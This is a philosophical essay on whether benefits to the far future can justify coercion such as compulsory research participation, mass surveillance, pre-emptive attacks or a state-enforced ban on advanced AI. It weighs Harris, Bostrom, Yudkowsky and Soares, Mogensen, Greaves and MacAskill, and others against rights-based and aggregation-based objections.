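Governments already coerce people for the public good in many ways, and defenders of compulsory research can ask why research should be an exception. The bioethicist John Harris asks this about medical research in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005). He argues that people have a duty to support such research, and sometimes to take part in it as subjects. Research prevents serious harm, and he thinks people who could reasonably help prevent a harm share responsibility for it if they do nothing. He also argues that those who refuse to contribute are unfairly free riding, since almost everyone benefits from past research, for instance through vaccines.

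Harris points out that most people accept compulsory seat belts, quarantine, schooling and taxation. His main comparison is with jury service. When he wrote, a British court could summon any citizen between 18 and 70 for at least ten days and fine those who failed to appear. He thinks the case for compulsion is at least as strong in research, because saving lives is a major product of science but only a minor product of jury trials.

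He thinks compulsory participation in research is justifiable in principle, but he doesn't advocate it. He sees compulsion as a last resort, for when voluntary methods have failed or the research is urgent and overwhelmingly important. If taking part would be risky and onerous, he thinks conscription would almost certainly be wrong even if the benefits to others were equally large, because it is unfair to make any particular person bear such burdens. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, add that what people owe should be proportionate to the risks and burdens they would face.

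By this standard, a state might be allowed to demand a blood sample, but hardly to conscript an engineer for several years. Choosing engineers by lottery would be fairer but wouldn't reduce the burden on those chosen. Harris also believes that military conscription can be justifiable, which is a better precedent for conscripting engineers. But people who accept military conscription usually have defense against an invading army in mind, and a delay in technology is not that kind of threat.

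Even the milder duty is controversial. The philosopher Iain Brassington challenges it in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*. Chan and Harris report that one of his objections is that people already pay for research through taxes and insurance, so they aren't free riders. They reply that someone who contributes 50p towards a £10 ride still isn't paying his share, and that money alone may not produce enough volunteers. They add that if a swimmer is drowning and the lifeguard has abandoned his post, having paid for the lifeguard doesn't excuse the other bathers from helping. Brassington was not persuaded, as he explains in *Defending the Duty to Research?* (2011).

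The lifeguard example shows that paying someone to do a duty doesn't always discharge it, but a duty to help doesn't automatically entitle the state to choose what kind of help people give. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* replies to Harris along these lines. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. If the duty to help medicine is imperfect, a woman who volunteers at a hospice may have done her part, in which case the state would be demanding more than she owes if it forced her into a drug trial.

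*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* bases the duty on a hypothetical agreement instead. Nobody knows what healthcare they will need, so everyone has a reason to agree to a system in which people take part in research. Like the tax for a cure, this agreement is meant to benefit the people who make it.

None of these arguments requires us to value the creation of extra people. Chan and Harris do think we have duties to future generations, and just as much reason to benefit future people as people alive today. If we put a slow-acting poison in a reservoir and it became active after two hundred years, we would harm whoever drank the water then. But those people will exist and need help, whereas the billion people whom a delay prevents from existing will never need medicine.

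Chan and Harris say it isn't easy to tell when there has been enough research. If the duty lasts as long as research could save someone, it may never end. Long before Harris wrote, the philosopher Hans Jonas rejected the idea that progress must keep up any particular pace, in work that began with a 1968 conference on medical experiments, according to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*. In a passage quoted in *Who's Winning the IRB Wars?* (2018), he calls progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment" and says there is nothing sacred about its tempo. He writes that slower progress against disease grieves patients but does not threaten society, whereas losing moral values through too ruthless a pursuit of progress would.

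Harris has a good answer to part of this. He says the conflict is between two groups of vulnerable people, the subjects of research and the patients who need its results, rather than between individuals and an abstract society. A dying patient may take little comfort in knowing that society will survive her. Still, Jonas's distinction weakens the case for compulsion, because quarantine and wartime conscription are emergency measures. If slow medical progress is not an emergency, a state needs more than the promise of earlier benefits to justify measures like these. An epidemic that threatened to destroy society would be different, even on Jonas's reasoning.

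Rules that slow technology down are easier to defend when they resemble rules people already accept, such as the licensing of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Bostrom suggests similar rules for biotechnology, including background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a machine to make it. Ordinary concern about epidemics is enough to support these rules. The comparison gives much less support to raiding laboratories or watching everybody all the time, because people don't already accept such things. A defender of those measures could argue that higher stakes justify heavier burdens, but that argument relies on the stakes rather than the comparison.

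### Attackers, obstructers and bystanders

People accept much harsher coercion when it protects someone from an attack. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that people will die if AI is slowed down, and that preventing an AI that would have saved them is a form of murder. If he is right, the people who slow AI down are attackers, and others may be entitled to stop them by force.

In a variation on the drowning swimmer case, one man holds her head under the water, another blocks the lifeguard's path, and a sunbather ignores her cries. Most people would allow a bystander to use serious force against the attacker, even lethal force if nothing less would save her. The bystander may also shove the man blocking the lifeguard, and perhaps injure him if he won't move. The sunbather behaves badly if he could easily help, and some countries would punish him for it, but few people think the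 bystander may force him into a dangerous sea at gunpoint.

An engineer who refuses to work on a cure is like a sunbather who doesn't help a drowning swimmer. An official who bans the cure is more like a man who blocks the lifeguard, because she stops people who want to help. She needs a better excuse than the engineer does, but she isn't like someone who drowns the swimmer, because the disease kills the patients and the cure might not have worked.

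An official who bans a technology that might kill healthy people may well have an excuse, because she could be preventing a danger rather than obstructing a rescue. If a lifeguard were about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of children to reach a swimmer, a man who blocked him would be protecting the children. Whether the official has a similar excuse depends on how dangerous the technology is, and Andreessen can't settle that by calling the delay murder.

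Even if an official bans a safe cure by mistake, her opponents would not be justified in responding with violence. People may use force in defence of others only when it is necessary, and here they can go to the courts, the press and the voters. If excessive caution counted as an attack, a patient's family would be justified in shooting a drug agency's staff for taking too long over a review.

Chan and Harris might object to treating the sunbather so leniently, since they think failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it. But if that justified using as much force against him as against the attacker, it would also justify using that much force against anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of saving a stranger's life. More plausibly, how much force others may use against someone is a separate question from how badly he behaves. This view fits better with Chan and Harris's own reluctance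 to conscript people for research.

Defence of others is a much better argument for stopping a dangerous project than for forcing people to hurry. A laboratory that might kill everyone exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise face, even if its staff mean well. How much force is permissible depends on the probability of the harm as well as its size. Every driver exposes strangers to some risk of death, but that does not justify shooting drivers. A project with a 10% chance of killing eight billion people causes 800 million deaths in expectation, far more than any ordinary lawful activity. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, fewer than some legal industries cause.

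The potential victims in these cases are people the project could kill, so the argument does not support using coercion to speed up settlement and bring more people into existence.

### Striking first

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an unusually direct defence of force against a country that develops a dangerous technology. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, and that other laboratories will soon be able to build one too. Using assemblers to make tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere is much easier than building a defence against them. Sooner or later, a hostile government, a hate group or a lone psychopath will release some.

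Bostrom argues that responsible countries should then regulate assemblers until they have built reliable defences. They wouldn't have to ban the machines, but they would have to restrict their use effectively and monitor everyone. If a country refuses to join, a powerful state or coalition may attack it under these conditions:

1. Failing to act would, with high probability, lead to existential catastrophe.
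2. All efforts to persuade the country to join have failed.
3. The intervention is decisive enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no greater than that requires.

He adds that it may be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. He regards the decision to develop the technology without sufficient regulation as an act of aggression, because it endangers the rest of the world even more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would.

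The argument for coercion is hard to reject in the case he describes, but he assumes most of what a real government would have to find out, including that destructive robots are easier to build than defences and that somebody will eventually release them. Real governments would have only uncertain forecasts, which the country under threat would probably dispute.

If a catastrophe is highly likely to kill everyone, concern for people now alive is reason enough to prevent it, so the argument doesn't depend on the value of a vast future. Bostrom is less careful elsewhere in the paper, where he writes that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to take countermeasures against a "major existential risk", without requiring that the catastrophe be likely. He also says that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its probability were only about 1%. That is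 reasonable, but a risk can deserve serious attention without justifying an attack on another country.

Bostrom also recommends a milder policy, differential technological development, in which governments would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as vaccines and sensors that detect disease. They could do much of this with grants. To justify force, a state would have to show that protective technology could not arrive in time, which Bostrom simply supposes in the case of the assembler.

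### The vulnerable world

Seventeen years later, Bostrom considered what would protect civilisation against dangerous inventions in general. He compared invention to taking balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

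According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
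- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts for more than a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks that even people who dislike surveillance or world government would prefer them to a disaster on this scale. His argument is therefore mainly about harm to people who would be alive at the time, not about the future value lost by delay.

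He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they call for different measures.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance and policing that stop them in advance |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A state can destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons by striking first | Strong global governance |
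| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Enforced limits, with global governance to make every state adopt them |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution before using the technology |

Types 2a and 2b resemble the case of the rival laboratories, and a large enough penalty could solve them. Type 1 is harder because some people don't care whether they are punished. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation at any cost the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks halving their number might reduce the risk from Type 1 by only 5% or 10%, because, for all anyone knows, destruction by the next black ball is as likely to require just one such person as hundreds of them.

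A state would therefore have to stop them before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers who see something alarming can send police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP. Bostrom thinks that if easily made bombs had already ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

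Building such a system would take years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore discusses building it in advance and using it sparingly until an emergency, although he accepts that this could make oppression more likely.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that we have a pro tanto reason (one that other considerations might outweigh) to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance therefore has about a tenth as much reason to build the Panopticon as someone who is certain of it, but the loss of privacy would be just as great. Hanson (2018),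 in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom uses the value lost to delay mainly as a reason not to stop developing technology. He rejects a general halt because permanent technological stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. In a note, he describes a "bleeding world" that constantly loses value, for example because people are dying of old age. Someone who sees the world this way may worry more about ordinary deaths than about black balls. She might even welcome the Panopticon and accept its coercion to avoid delay, since Bostrom thinks that effective surveillance and global governance together would make it safe to keep developing technology.

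### A ban enforced by states

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a worldwide ban on advanced AI combines defence of others with the argument from collective action. They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone will die. A company or country that stops on its own achieves little while its rivals continue, so Yudkowsky and Soares want states to enforce the ban everywhere. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

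If supporters of the proposed ban are right about the danger, the ban satisfies Bostrom's condition that catastrophe be highly probable. The case for it also depends little on how much we value future generations, because the eight billion people alive today would be among the victims. Opponents would then have to argue that milder measures would be enough, or that the ban would fail or cause something even worse.

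Yudkowsky and Soares oppose violence by private individuals. This is consistent with believing that a laboratory is about to kill everyone, because people may use force in defence of others only if it has a reasonable chance of protecting them. Someone who attacked one laboratory would leave its rivals free to carry on, and would probably turn the public against the treaty the attacker wanted. States can change every developer's incentives at once by enforcing a public law, and developers can avoid the penalties by obeying it.

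The argument changes for someone who thinks the danger is much smaller. If superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, a ten-year ban must lower the risk by at least eight percentage points to save more people alive today than die because of the delay. If the total risk is only 2%, even a ban that removed all of it would fail this test. Supporters could still argue that a 2% chance of losing humanity's whole future is far worse than ten years of delay. But their case for force would then depend on future people who might never exist, because they could no longer defend the ban simply as a way to save people alive today.

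## Do rights against coercion give way when the stakes are vast?

Anyone who justifies coercion by its benefits to the far future has to explain why those benefits override the rights of the people coerced. Most people think even a serious right can give way in an emergency. But if a right gives way when enough lives are at stake, and the future might hold 10³⁰ lives, a government that wants to settle space could seemingly override anyone's rights. The best way to avoid this conclusion is to restrict which benefits can override a right, rather than make rights absolute.

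### Absolute limits and thresholds

The philosopher Robert Nozick made side-constraints famous in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he distinguishes them from goals. A government whose goal was to minimise violations of rights would jail an innocent man if that would prevent five kidnappings. A government that treats rights as side-constraints would refuse, because the constraint applies to its own conduct and not to the total number of violations. Nozick's reason is that people are separate, so when one person suffers for the sake of others, their gains don't compensate him. Likewise, the happiness of people in other galaxies doesn't compensate a conscripted engineer, however many there are.

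If side-constraints are absolute, no amount of future value can justify conscripting anyone. But an absolute constraint would also forbid jailing one innocent person for a week to stop a plague that would kill everyone, including that person. Few people can accept that, and in a footnote Nozick leaves open whether constraints may give way to avert what he calls "catastrophic moral horror".

Absolutists also have trouble with risk. Every criminal court has some chance of jailing an innocent person. If no benefit could justify taking that chance, there could be no courts, so an absolutist has to set a numerical limit on how large the chance can be.

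Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint applies until the harm averted or the good achieved reaches some high level. They might say that a government may not jail an innocent person to save five lives, but may do so to save a million. Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, jailing the person is a grave wrong when it saves 999,999 people but permissible when it saves one more, although that life is worth no more than the others.

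A threshold deontologist can reply that the threshold is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are clearly bald. She can also say that the constraint counts heavily against coercion and each life saved counts a little in its favor, so the life that finally justifies coercion need not be special. She still can't say exactly how much the constraint counts, but few moral judgments come with exact figures. The exact figure makes little difference anyway when the possible benefit is astronomical.

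### One chance in 10²³

Suppose an engineer's right not to be conscripted gives way once conscription would save a million lives. On Bostrom's count for simulated minds, settling the supercluster one second earlier gains 10²⁹ lives. If we multiply those lives by the probability p that conscription gains the second, the right gives way as soon as

p × 10²⁹ ≥ 10⁶, or p ≥ 10⁻²³

That is roughly the chance of tossing a coin 76 times and getting heads every time. The table shows the results for higher thresholds and for Bostrom's smaller count for biological people, which gives 10¹³ lives a second.

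| Lives needed to override the right | Chance needed, simulated minds | Chance needed, biological people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | 8 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,250 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 1 billion | No chance is enough |

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. A threshold of 10²⁰ lives would protect the engineer from being coerced for a slightly less than one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about simulated minds one second sooner. But it would also forbid jailing him for a week to save everybody now alive, since 10²⁰ is more than ten billion times the present population. A threshold low enough to let us save the present population is far too low to protect him from being coerced for very unlikely gains in the supercluster.

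This problem comes from three assumptions, any of which a threshold deontologist can reject without becoming an absolutist: that possible people count in full, that a small chance of saving many lives counts as much as the certainty of saving fewer, and that such benefits can be added together without limit. So the problem doesn't show that thresholds themselves are a mistake.

A defender of coercion could instead accept the calculation and conscript the engineer, but the same calculation would apply to almost everything a government does. Banning a technology, closing a newspaper or forcing a gifted student to study physics could also change the date of settlement by a second. The calculation depends on the net chance of gaining time, which nobody can estimate to within one part in 10²³. If somebody could, rights would protect people only when the net effect on the future was almost exactly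 zero. That would amount to maximising expected value, which threshold deontologists set out to avoid.

The remaining possibility is that lives like these don't count towards the threshold, perhaps because it includes only people who have a claim to be saved. That probably excludes people who will never exist if settlement comes late. The threshold then gives much more sensible results. If a project might kill all eight billion people alive, a threshold of a million lives is reached when the chance of that is about one in 8,000. This is still a small risk, but officials can at least use evidence to argue about it.

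Someone who accepts the total view will ask why lives that make the world better can't help to justify an act. She may suspect that threshold deontologists exclude these lives just to avoid an unwelcome answer. Threshold deontologists need an independent reason to exclude them, and philosophers have looked for one in the debate over how much the size of a benefit affects what we ought to do.

### What the stakes-sensitivity argument leaves out

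According to Mogensen, Greaves and MacAskill appealed in 2019 to the broad Stakes Principle, on which constraints tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake. That principle would make conscription easy to defend. Their 2021 argument is much more careful:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
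2. The most important decisions people face today are of this kind.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They have argued separately that the best options in such decisions are those that do most for the far future. Together, these claims imply that someone deciding where to give money, for example, ought to give it where it will most improve the far future.

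Greaves and MacAskill support their first premise with the example of emergencies such as war, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. They also cite Thomas Nagel's observation that consequences matter more in public morality than in private morality, and suggest that this is partly because governments usually make decisions with more at stake.

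The premise applies only where there is no serious side-constraint, so it stops applying as soon as an official threatens engineers with prison to conscript them. It is compatible with the view that torture, for instance, is always wrong. An engineer who accepts the argument may conclude that he ought to change careers, but the argument does not establish that anyone may force him to.

Taxes are a less clear case. Greaves and MacAskill think society could spend much more on the far future without violating any serious side-constraint. Nozick would disagree, because he held that taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour. People who accept ordinary taxes can use Greaves and MacAskill's argument to defend a tax for research without claiming that rights give way once the stakes are high enough.

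Even if the engineer has a duty to help, the state may not be entitled to enforce it. Barrett's *Social Beneficence* describes a common assumption in political philosophy that justice is enforceable but beneficence is not. On this assumption, a court may make a man repay what he stole but not make him give to charity. The assumption is probably too simple, since some countries punish people who ignore a drowning swimmer. But a defender of conscription still has to explain why the engineer's duty is also an exception.

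### The World Cup case

Mogensen tries to show that the amount of value at stake doesn't settle what we ought to do, even when no right stands in the way. He uses a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Many people think we ought to rescue him, however many viewers are watching.

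If each viewer's enjoyment has some value, and enough small goods can outweigh any large one, then leaving Jones there is the better outcome if the audience is large enough. Suppose his hour of pain is as bad as a million viewers missing the match. With a billion viewers, rescuing him loses a thousand times as much value as it gains. A larger audience would increase the loss, but most people would still stop the broadcast to rescue him. Mogensen adds that, for his purpose, rescuing Jones need only be permissible.

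One could reply that rescuing Jones is always the better outcome, because no amount of entertainment outweighs agony. Mogensen answers with a series of comparisons. Sparing many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's is surely better than sparing Jones. Sparing far more people a pain slightly milder than that is better still. Continuing this way, we eventually reach a vast number of people who are annoyed at missing a football match. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then letting them watch is better than rescuing Jones.

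At each step, we ought to help the larger group, but on Mogensen's view it doesn't follow that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is. He denies that if we ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, then we ought to do A rather than C. The railway cases show why. We ought to divert the train towards one person rather than let it kill five, and we ought to let it kill the five rather than push her into its path. The principle would then require us to divert the train and kill her rather than push her and leave her injured, even though pushing her would be better for her and worse for nobody.

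Mogensen directs the case at the broad Stakes Principle, but it is also a problem for the narrower premise that Greaves and MacAskill defend. If we leave Jones in the transmitter room, we allow his suffering rather than inflict it, so arguably no serious side-constraint forbids leaving him there. Leaving him there also requires little personal sacrifice from us. With enough viewers, their premise therefore seems to imply that we ought to let the match continue. To avoid this conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill would have to deny that the viewers' enjoyment adds up to high stakes or accept that not all value matters in deciding what we ought to do. They discuss the second possibility and treat it as the more plausible way to resist their premise.

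The case by itself does little to support the objection to conscripting the engineers, because the people who would benefit would gain entire lives, and a life is not trivial compared with a few years in prison. It supports the objection only if a tiny chance of a life is more like an hour of football than like a life.

### Adding up small claims

Views on which we ought to rescue Jones limit how far we can add up people's claims. On the strictest, such as the version of contractualism described earlier, we never add them. On more moderate views, known as limited aggregation, we may add a group's claims only if each is strong enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side. If we can save either one person's life or a thousand people's legs, the thousand claims count together, because losing a leg is serious even compared with death. If the thousand people only had headaches,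 their claims wouldn't count.

If we measure claims by people's prospects, limited aggregation protects the engineer from the coin-tossing calculation. Each of the 10²⁹ possible people has one chance in 10²³ of getting a life of a hundred years, an expected gain of about 30 quadrillionths of a second of life. The engineer faces five years in prison. None of their claims comes close to his, so we may not add them up against him, however many possible people there are.

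Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that this problem is widespread among efforts to help the far future. She says these efforts conflict with plausible doubts about aggregating (adding up) different people's claims, whether we judge those claims by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. Marina Moreno reaches a similar conclusion about views that reject aggregation in her article in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), an issue of the *Intergenerational Justice Review*. Karri Heikkinen also finds that prioritizing the far future conflicts with these views, and traces the conflict to the Stakes Principle.

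Mogensen agrees that limits on adding up different people's claims refute the Stakes Principle, but he doesn't think they decide whether we have a duty to improve the far future. He says nobody should take seriously the view that a large benefit to one person always matters more than a tiny chance of a comparable benefit for each of many others. On that view, we would have to cure one dying patient rather than vaccinate the whole population, even if vaccination would save millions of lives.

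Greaves and MacAskill make a related objection. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could expect to make hardly any difference to any particular person. They think such people are sometimes obliged to act, and that the natural explanation is how much is at stake. In a note, they concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. That difference is important when helping the future means harming an identified person, such as someone the state has imprisoned.

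The vaccine example is strong partly because a campaign on that scale would almost certainly save somebody. Conscripting an engineer for a 10⁻²³ chance of an earlier settlement would almost certainly achieve nothing, so we can give the vaccinated group priority without having to conscript the engineer. Whether such tiny chances should influence anyone's decisions is a wider question about rational choice, but a threshold deontologist can at least refuse to let them override a right.

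Limited aggregation protects the engineer much less against a plan that might well work. If conscription had a 1% chance of bringing settlement forward, each possible person's chance would be worth a year of life. A year is arguably close enough to a five-year prison term for us to add the claims together, and 10²⁹ of them would then easily override his right. His defenders would have to argue instead that possible people have no such claims.

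Mogensen therefore treats the non-identity problem as the central issue. Greaves and MacAskill reply that if this problem removed our duties to future people, it would undermine ordinary climate policy too. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any policy that reduces it will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks we owe future people nothing. It is less effective against someone who wants to protect the engineers, because she can support a fuel tax for the sake of whoever lives in 2300 without accepting that anyone has a claim to be created. Climate policy also does not show how much force the state may use. Hardly anyone who supports a fuel tax concludes that governments may conscript engineers to build wind turbines.

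### Must we make the future go as well as possible?

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* that we have no duty to bring about the best future. She treats helping others as an imperfect duty, which means that we should help often enough but need not choose what is best for others, even when we would give up little by doing so. If she is right, the state can't defend conscripting the engineer by saying that it only makes him do his duty.

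Many philosophers explain this freedom as protection against excessive demands. They start with a general duty to do as much good as possible, then allow people to refuse when the sacrifice is too great. Unruh denies that this general duty exists. On her view, an engineer who spends his life designing hospital equipment needs no excuse for not working on spacecraft, even if he would have been equally happy in either career. Future people are among the many people he might choose to help.

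The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends the stakes-sensitivity argument with an example. A woman has her finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to rescue a drowning man. She would give up nothing by pressing it. She takes her finger away and explains that saving him would not advance music, the cause she has chosen to support. Chappell thinks this would be indecent, and it is hard to disagree.

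Chappell then adds a button that supports the arts, and supposes that only the first button pressed will work. Some people may now think she is free to choose the arts. But if the rescue button would prevent a genocide, she must surely press it. He concludes that whatever freedom we have to favour our own projects depends on how much is at stake.

Unruh quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that a kind person helps particular people or causes rather than trying to increase the total good in the world. Chappell agrees that we should care about individuals, but he thinks someone who cares about each of them equally and weighs their interests fairly will choose what is best overall. He adds that a good person does more than her duty. Even if she has no duty to choose the best option, she has reason to choose it, and someone deciding how to use her life or money should want to know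 what she has reason to do.

Chappell's button examples are a strong objection to the most permissive reading of Unruh, on which we may let people die even when saving them would require no sacrifice. They support coercion only weakly. Pressing a button requires no sacrifice and violates nobody's rights, while conscription takes years from somebody who has refused to give them. Chappell's point about good people also concerns what they would choose for themselves. Even if an ideally virtuous engineer would volunteer, the state doesn't normally imprison people for being less than ideally virtuous.

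A commenter on Chappell's essay raises Mogensen's objection that benefits may add up without limit when we rank outcomes but not when we decide how to act. Chappell doubts that ranking outcomes and deciding how to act can differ like this. He finds it odd to think that you ought to do something and also ought to hope you fail. On the view he doubts, an official who refuses to conscript the engineers would also have to hope that she gives in.

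The official could avoid the oddity by hoping to keep her word as well as keeping it. Chappell himself says that we should compare whole situations, including how people bring them about. A world in which the state settles the galaxy with forced labour can then be less worth hoping for than one in which it leaves the engineers alone, even if the first contains far more happiness. But she would have to say how much worse the forced labour makes that world, which brings back the threshold.

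### Does a trip to the shops violate a side-constraint?

In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Mogensen and William MacAskill challenge the defence of rights by arguing that people who think harming is worse than failing to help are committed either to doing almost nothing or to devoting themselves to the far future. If the argument is sound, a side-constraint against harm does not rule out putting the far future first.

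The argument starts with an ordinary act, such as driving to the supermarket for milk. The driver holds up other people on the road, some of whom will conceive children later that day. Even a few minutes' delay changes which children are born, and so which descendants they have. Over the centuries, some people will die young who would have lived long lives if the driver had stayed at home, and others will live long lives instead of dying young.

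A consequentialist can treat these effects as cancelling out. But if causing a death counts ten times as heavily as preventing one, a drive that eventually causes a million early deaths and prevents a million others has the moral weight of nine million deaths against it. Getting milk could not justify that. If the driver stays at home, just as many people die, but he only allows their deaths. Almost any activity has similar effects, so the safest course seems to be to do as little as possible.

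Mogensen and MacAskill suggest that such a person might escape by doing enormous good for the distant future, which could compensate for all the harm. People who object to sacrificing individuals for the greater good would then have to make the good of the far future their main concern.

But if the argument worked, having children would normally be wrong too, because having a child changes who will live in later centuries at least as surely as driving to the shops does. Most deontologists reject that conclusion. Working to make a long future more likely doesn't avoid the problem, because it also makes it more likely that people will suffer in that future. If harms count ten times as heavily as benefits, this work is forbidden unless the future contains at least ten times as much benefit as comparable harm. If harms count heavily enough, people would have to avoid helping humanity survive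 at all.

It is less clear where the argument goes wrong. One possibility is that ordinary lives contain so much more good than bad that the benefits of creating people outweigh the harms, even when the harms count for more. Another is that the driver doesn't harm anyone in the relevant sense. If he cuts off a bank robber in traffic, the robber might arrive three minutes late and carry out a slightly different robbery. The driver would have affected what happens, but nobody would say he harmed the bank's customers. He may be no more responsible for deaths that result, centuries later, from a delay on the way to the supermarket.

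An official who imprisons an engineer has no such excuse. She knows who he is and intends to lock him up, and he would be free if she left him alone. Deontologists can therefore limit side-constraints to harms for which somebody is responsible in this way. That limit permits everyday acts such as shopping without weakening the engineer's right. It also means that a cautious regulator is not to blame for every death that follows from her decisions over the next thousand years.

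### Growth within rights

The economist Tyler Cowen gives the far future great weight in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argues that societies should seek the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain, as long as they respect human rights that are absolute or nearly so.

Small differences in growth rates make a large difference to the size of an economy over time. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be about 2.7 times as large after a century as one that grows by 1%, and about seven times as large after two centuries. If future people matter as much as we do, anyone who can permanently raise the growth rate may do far more for human welfare than someone who relieves hardship today.

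Pursuing growth alone would be ruthless. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen reports Cowen's suggestion that utilitarians might have to take money from the poor and give it to the rich. The rich earn higher returns on their wealth, so the transfer could raise growth, and over a long enough future the extra growth might outweigh the hardship. Mogensen notes many grounds for doubt, including evidence that inequality slows growth. He takes the argument less as a serious proposal than as a challenge to philosophers who assume that utilitarianism favours helping today's poor.

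Rights limit some kinds of coercion for the sake of growth much more than others. A nearly absolute right against forced labour would stop a government from conscripting engineers, but not obviously from taxing the poor to subsidise investors. People might also have a right against such taxes, but a right broad enough to forbid them might forbid many ordinary taxes too. So people who object to the subsidy may need to appeal to fairness, or to the claims of the poor, as well as to rights against coercion.

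If growth is as valuable as Cowen believes, governments can't treat rights as just another consideration to weigh against it. Suppose a programme of forced labour would raise the growth rate from 2% to 2.1% for a century. By the end, everyone would be about 10% richer than they would otherwise have been, and they would stay 10% richer if growth then returned to 2%. Over a long enough future, the total gain would exceed any value we might place on the labourers' freedom. Cowen can still allow exceptions for real catastrophes, since his rights need only be nearly absolute. But if he counted slower growth as a catastrophe because the losses add up over thousands of years, almost any rights violation that raised growth would qualify as an exception.

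## Can fallible agents act on small chances of vast value?

Suppose the head of the CIA tells the American president that someone in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody can identify or locate him, so the only sure way to stop him is to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Haggstrom, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's treatment of superintelligence, described this case in 2016 because he worried about what might happen if a president took Bostrom's arithmetic literally.

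The attack would kill the people of Germany, about 84 million. If we count only people now alive, it is absurd, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But if extinction would also prevent the 100 trillion future lives estimated by Greaves and colleagues, the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than the attack would destroy. With 10³⁰ future lives, the attack seems to save, in expectation, more than ten quadrillion times as many people as it kills.

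Haggstrom points out that this calculation is incomplete, because destroying Germany would destabilise world politics, and he thinks it would raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million. Suppose the attack had a 1% chance of starting a wider war, and that war had a 1% chance of ending humanity. The attack would remove a one-in-a-million risk and add one a hundred times as large. A president who maximised expected value correctly would not attack, but Haggstrom doubts that we can trust world leaders to see this. He concludes that some acts are wrong however much future value is at stake. Bostrom's own conditions for a pre-emptive attack, which require a high probability of catastrophe, would also rule out this attack.

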